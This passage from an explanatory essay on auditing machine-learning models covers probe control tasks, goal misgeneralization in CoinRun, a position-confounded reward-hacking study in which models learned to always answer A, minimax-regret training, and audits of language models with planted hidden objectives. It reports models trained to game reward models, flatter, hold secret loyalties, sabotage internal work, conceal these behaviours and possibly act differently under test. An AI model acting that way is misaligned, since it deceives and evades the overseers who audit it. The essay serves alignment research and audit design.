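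It is also possible that the probe detects MATH-500's style and range of topics rather than memorization. Such a probe would also stay below the threshold on other benchmarks, so new questions written in the style of MATH-500 would be a more demanding negative control.

### Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a related problem, which is that a powerful probe can learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identify parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

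Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, and a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The first is one point more accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 5 points, against 26 for the second. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern, with linear probes about as accurate as probes with a hidden layer but much more selective.

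A probe with high selectivity can still rely on a shortcut, because random labels, like shuffled ones, are unrelated to both the shortcut and the real feature. If most harmful requests in a training set contain the word "bomb", a simple probe can learn to detect that word, score well on the real labels and still fail the control task. Its selectivity is then high, which makes it look trustworthy.

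*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect malicious requests did poorly on data unlike their training set, and that simple classifiers based on short word sequences performed comparably. Controlled experiments showed that the probes had learned trigger words and instruction patterns instead of harmfulness.

An auditor can check for this by first training a classifier on the words alone. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the probe detects harm. The auditor can then separate wording from meaning by using harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and harmful requests in ordinary language. If a language model rewrites requests to produce these examples, it should rewrite both the harmful and the harmless ones. Otherwise the probe could learn to recognize the language model's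 style.

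## When the model has learned the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct in every level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the monsters and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

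This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model stays competent in new situations but acts as though it had a different goal from the intended one. The substitute goal, here reaching the end of the level, is called a *proxy*. It fitted the training levels as well as the intended goal did and was apparently easier to learn.

The agent still collected some coins, perhaps by accident. To estimate how many it would collect that way, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent touched an invisible coin. This is effectively a negative control, because an agent can't aim for a coin it can't see. Shah, Varma and colleagues ran a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Another follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent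 in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### The same failure as a shortcut, or a different one?

Shah and colleagues treat shortcuts in image classifiers as examples of goal misgeneralization. They define this as a case where a model in a new setting is still capable of the intended task, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally. One of their examples is the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied, where the substitute goal is to detect the hospital.

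This description fits a network that follows a cue nearly all the time, but it fits the invented pneumonia model poorly. That model's flags match the scanner type on 1,700 of the 2,000 images (85%) and the diagnosis on 1,740 (87%). Neither detecting the scanner type nor detecting pneumonia describes its behaviour well, so it is more accurate to say that the model relies partly on a spurious feature.

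The two failures are also arguably different in kind. An agent acts over many steps, so its route can show whether it is pursuing a goal or has broken down. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid world by calculating how probable each route was for a goal-seeking agent and for an arbitrary fixed policy. A route to the goal's old location was far more probable for the goal-seeking agent (about e⁻¹⁴ against e⁻³⁰). A route from an agent that failed when its starting point moved was less probable for the goal-seeking agent (e⁻⁷² against e⁻⁶⁹). The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

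An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can also do more harm than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained beside an expert that knew the order. When they paired it with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and was repeatedly penalised. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties. A classifier that relies on the scanner makes errors too, but it doesn't overcome obstacles to reach a wrong goal, as an agent can.

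The difference affects how much damage to expect, but it matters much less for detection, because in both cases the auditor has to tell apart two rules that give the same outputs on the training data.

### Two empty cells

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built something like CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 training questions with four options each, and always put the correct answer at option A. The training set therefore contains 5,064 options:

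| | At position A | At position B, C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,266 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 3,798 |

Suppose the correct answer to every training question is option A, and a model always chooses it. The model may have learned to solve the problems, or it may have learned to choose A. To adjust for correctness, an auditor would compare correct options at A with correct options in other positions, and do the same for incorrect options. Neither comparison is possible in the training data because every correct option is at A and every incorrect option is elsewhere, which is a complete failure of overlap.

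If the correct option is always at A in the training data, a regression can't separate the effect of being correct from the effect of being at A. Suppose the model gives an option b points for being correct and c points for being at A. The regression can estimate only the sum b + c. A model that solves the problems (b = 10, c = 0) makes the same choice on every training question as a model that ignores them and picks A (b = 0, c = 10).

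A single empty cell would be less serious. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) give an example in which one of the eight combinations of an exposure and two background variables contains no people. An analyst who assumes that the background variables do not interact can fill the gap using the other seven. In the table above, two opposite cells are empty, so b and c cannot be separated even under that assumption.

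Sensitivity analysis also fails. Here position is the exposure and correctness is the confounder. Every option at A is correct and no other option is, so the ratio R in the bounding factor is infinite and the factor reduces to g, the ratio by which correctness raises the chance that the model picks an option at a given position. The auditor could estimate g only from data in the empty cells. Its value is 1 for a model that ignores correctness and has no upper limit for a model that solves every problem. The auditor would therefore have to assume how much the model relies on correctness, which is what the audit is meant to find out, to calculate the factor.

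More data helps only if the cells are empty by chance. Zivich and colleagues distinguish combinations that can't occur from those that happen to be missing from a sample. If a teacher shuffled the options and A happened to be the answer to all three questions on a quiz, a longer quiz would fill the cells. Mishra and colleagues deliberately placed the answer at A, so more questions made the same way would leave the cells empty. The zeros look the same in both cases, so the auditor has to find out how the data were made. Removing every confounder wouldn't help either. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* points out that data without overlap can't support valid causal conclusions even when there is no confounding.

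The obvious remedy is to create the missing cases. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, their agent learned to find coins anywhere. A few such cases are not always enough. In the Waterbirds dataset, 5% of the waterbirds were on land, and the network still relied on the background. An auditor who only wants to measure a finished model needs just a small set of new cases.

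### The model that always answers A

Mishra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They trained one version of each model with the correct answer always at A, and another on the same questions with the answers shuffled. In three stages, the models learned to give only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. The reward depended on the format and the letter, but never on the reasoning. They tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

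After shuffled training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% of the test questions correctly and chose A on 33%. After always-A training, it answered 26% correctly, close to guessing, and chose A on 99%. For Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 82% to 31% and the share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems despite receiving the same reward, but size alone did not determine which models were susceptible.

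The model's written reasoning suggests that training had not destroyed its ability to do mathematics, though the 26% alone could give that impression. In one example, the question was how much more one juice box cost than another. The model worked out the correct difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A.

Mishra and colleagues used two methods to count the test questions on which the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong. A strict check compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and a language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives these cases as a share of test questions, first by the strict check and then by the judge. The last column is for always-A models after 200 further training steps with shuffled answers.

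| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% | 17.8% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% | 0% / 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% | 1.2% / 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 5.4% | 0% / 0.5% |

The two methods give very different results for Qwen2.5-3B, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both show a large rise in the first three models, so those models kept at least part of the ability that their accuracy scores suggested they had lost.

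The habit spread to other material. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the share of A answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 27% after shuffled training and 77% after always-A training. The researchers also asked for career advice, offering a choice between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When the harmful option was at A, the always-A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 samples. When they swapped the options, it chose the harmful one in 0%. The original model and the version with shuffled training stayed at 4% and 0%. The always-A model had therefore learned to prefer a position rather than violence. This result comes from a single prompt and the most susceptible model, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

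Retraining repaired the models unevenly. Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely on the mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the harmful option in 70% of samples when that option was listed as A, and two of its three runs still answered A to about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. An auditor who stopped testing when accuracy on the original task recovered could miss the remaining preference for A.

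Several of these steps are negative controls, though the paper does not use the term. In a shuffled test, position is unrelated to correctness, so a preference for A points to bias. Swapping the career options is a cleaner version of the same test because only the position changes. The models with shuffled training serve as a placebo group. They went through the same process without the cue and did not develop the habit, so the process alone does not produce it. The rule about A was planted, so the experiment is also a positive control for the tests. Comparing the reasoning with the answer provides a different kind of evidence because it can reveal a conflict within a single response.

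### Predicting the goal from the training history

Studying other agents might show which goal an agent learned when its own training data can't. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned a single target, such as a red cross, and others learned two targets in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

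The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, they could use these scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second.

Their method for predicting these preferences assigns a value to each feature and simulates how training changes it. Take a simplified version in which the values start at zero, all features are equally easy to learn, and training continues until the target is worth 4 points. If w is the list of feature values and φ marks the target's features with ones, training changes the values to

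w + ((4 − φ · w) / (number of features in the target)) × φ

Training on a red cross gives red 2 points and cross 2 points. If the next target is a black cross, its shape already gives it 2 points, so training adds only 1 point each to black and cross. The agent ends up with cross at 3, red at 2 and black at 1. It would prefer a red ring to a black ring, although black was part of its latest target and red was not. If the agent had trained on the black cross first, black would end up above red.

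The full method also estimates how easily agents learn each feature and how often they confuse one feature with another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had a fairly small effect overall.

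An auditor could use this approach to decide which proxies to test first. The evidence about goals still comes from mazes that separate the features, so the method relies on tests of other agents for its overlap. Brown and Young used one network design, one kind of maze and one run per training sequence. They hope to extend the method to language models with many stages of training, but there is no comparable evidence yet that it would work for them.

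### Training against the largest regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the problem by finding the missing cases during training. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner.

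Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, this mouse is good enough. The paper proves more generally that a policy that pursues the proxy can count as nearly optimal when the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than training's margin of error.

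*Regret* is the best return possible in a level minus the return the agent gets. In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent learns to reduce it. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese isn't where the mouse goes, so the adversary chooses those levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose largest regret is within a small margin of the minimum is also within that margin of the best return on any mix of the same levels.

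In practice the results were good but less clear-cut. In the corner maze, ordinary training needed the cheese to be outside the corner in about 10% of levels, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most flexible method worked even when only 0.001% of levels distinguished the goals, if it could calculate the best possible return exactly. In a harder game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that return from the agent's past results. The agent had rarely done well in the levels that distinguished the goals, so the estimates of its regret there were poor.

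When no training level separated the goals, the methods failed unless the adversary could edit levels to create ones that did. The theory also assumes that the reward is correct on those levels, which is false for the hardest proxies.

### When the proxy is abstract

A language model may learn to seek approval instead of truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to human judges without being right more often. The report classifies this as goal misspecification because the feedback was an imperfect measure of what people wanted.

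The data here include false but convincing answers, but raters have marked many of them as good. Adjusting for the raters' labels therefore treats approval as truth, and minimax-regret training would reinforce the error. Editing the answers also fails, because changing how convincing an answer is usually changes its content too. Length was hard to isolate in reward models for the same reason.

The best reply is to write questions where truth and approval conflict and where the auditor can check the answer independently. These could ask about a popular misconception or a proof with a hidden mistake. A wrong answer isn't enough to show that the model is seeking approval, since it might share the misconception. The auditor can therefore ask the same question twice, describing the reader once as someone who believes the misconception and once as an expert who doesn't. If the answer changes to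 match the reader's belief, ignorance can't explain the change. Like swapping the career options, this test changes something that should not affect the answer.

There is some evidence that experiments can reveal such a broad goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, taught a model about errors that reward models make and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then displayed whatever behaviour it had been taught that reward models score highly, including behaviour that training had never reinforced. A collection of separate habits wouldn't extend to new cases in this way. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it was trained, and three found the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model for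 testing other audit methods.

### When nobody can list what should not matter

Someone has to name the variables before drawing a causal graph or editing a feature. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) tests an agent using a list of features. It takes the moments when the agent expects the most success, forces one feature at a time to an unusual value, and lets the agent continue. The agent may fail simply because the change made the task impossible, so the method compares it with agents that learned to work without certain features. If one of those does much better, the original agent was probably relying on a harmful correlation. This worked in two simple simulated traffic tasks, but the method can't break a correlation involving a feature missing from its list.

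No list of features to vary could be complete for a general assistant, because countless conditions stay fixed throughout training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for Alice and her friends. Its goal might be "book restaurants" or "book what Alice prefers", and nobody would have thought to vary whether there was a pandemic.

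Minimax-regret training can replace the list with a search. Its adversary looks for levels where the agent does badly, so nobody has to specify the proxy in advance. However, the adversary can search only the situations its simulator can produce, and a simulator built in 2019 would probably not have produced a pandemic.

Shah and colleagues also suggest training several models that fit the data equally well and asking a person to decide wherever the models' outputs differ. This doesn't require a list either, but it works only if the models do differ. In the CoinRun experiments, agents from different random starts learned the same wrong goal, so they would all have run past the coin and no case would have gone to a person. Varying the network design or the earlier training might produce more useful differences.

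### When the goals differ only in rare situations

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If two goals lead to different behaviour in one case out of 100,000, an auditor who tests 10,000 random cases has a 90% chance of seeing no difference. Average accuracy won't reveal the difference either. Without examples of these rare cases, worst-group accuracy can't include them as a group, and reweighting can't give them more weight.

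The adversary's search works much better here, because once it finds a revealing case it can keep it and generate more like it. An auditor can also construct the rare case directly if someone can describe it. The difficulty is knowing what the model should do in that case, since designers are least likely to have checked the reward on rare cases.

Some cases have not happened yet. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that received tasks labelled with years. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance for 2026 but not for 2027. A developer who retrained this model every year would always see success on the latest data, but the model would still underperform on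 the next year's tasks. Testing it on tasks with invented future dates would expose the problem, as long as the model treated them like real ones.

### When behaviour differs under test

Barzdukas and colleagues also showed that a model's behaviour can depend completely on an irrelevant label. They taught a small model to imitate two characters on multiple-choice questions. Alice answered questions marked "A" and refused those marked "B", and Bob did the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions marked "A". After this, the model almost always imitated Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on "A" questions and fell from 40% to 0% on "B" questions. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

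The researchers designed this failure, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces one like it. But suppose the labels were "test" and "real use", and a model could recognize them from small details. Every negative control, edit and made-up situation in the audit would then count as "test". The auditor's data would lack overlap because it would contain no cases of "real use", and more tests that the model recognizes wouldn't fix that. The auditor would need records of real use, or tests that the model can't distinguish from it. Both are hard to get. Records also bring back the problem of unmeasured differences between cases, and nobody can be sure that a test is realistic enough.

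Models with planted goals can at least show which methods find hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models, with 14 kinds of behaviour between them, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They had trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model with different tools and then made ten guesses, and an investigation succeeded if any of them was right.

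| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the answer for the model, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools that read or changed the models' activations helped only a little. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. How researchers plant a goal therefore affects how easy it is to find, as with planted shortcuts in images. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and a stronger one might make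 better use of the tools.

The AuditBench models hide their behaviour only when asked about it and don't behave better under test, so the benchmark doesn't fully cover the case at issue. Its scoring also doesn't penalise nine wrong guesses. In another blind audit, Anthropic included two harmless models and three that were trained to sabotage the company's internal work but generally behaved normally elsewhere. The harmless models are negative controls, without which an auditor who accused every model would appear to have a perfect record.

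In principle, inspecting internals is the best way to check a model that behaves well only under test, because they might reveal why it behaves well. Shah and colleagues warn that choosing models by such evidence could also select one that fools the method. Even without deception, an auditor can infer the wrong goal from a network's internals. The CoinRun network had a second output, called the critic, that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible, which correctly suggested that the coin didn't matter. But its estimate was highest just before the wall at the end, as if the goal were to reach the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.
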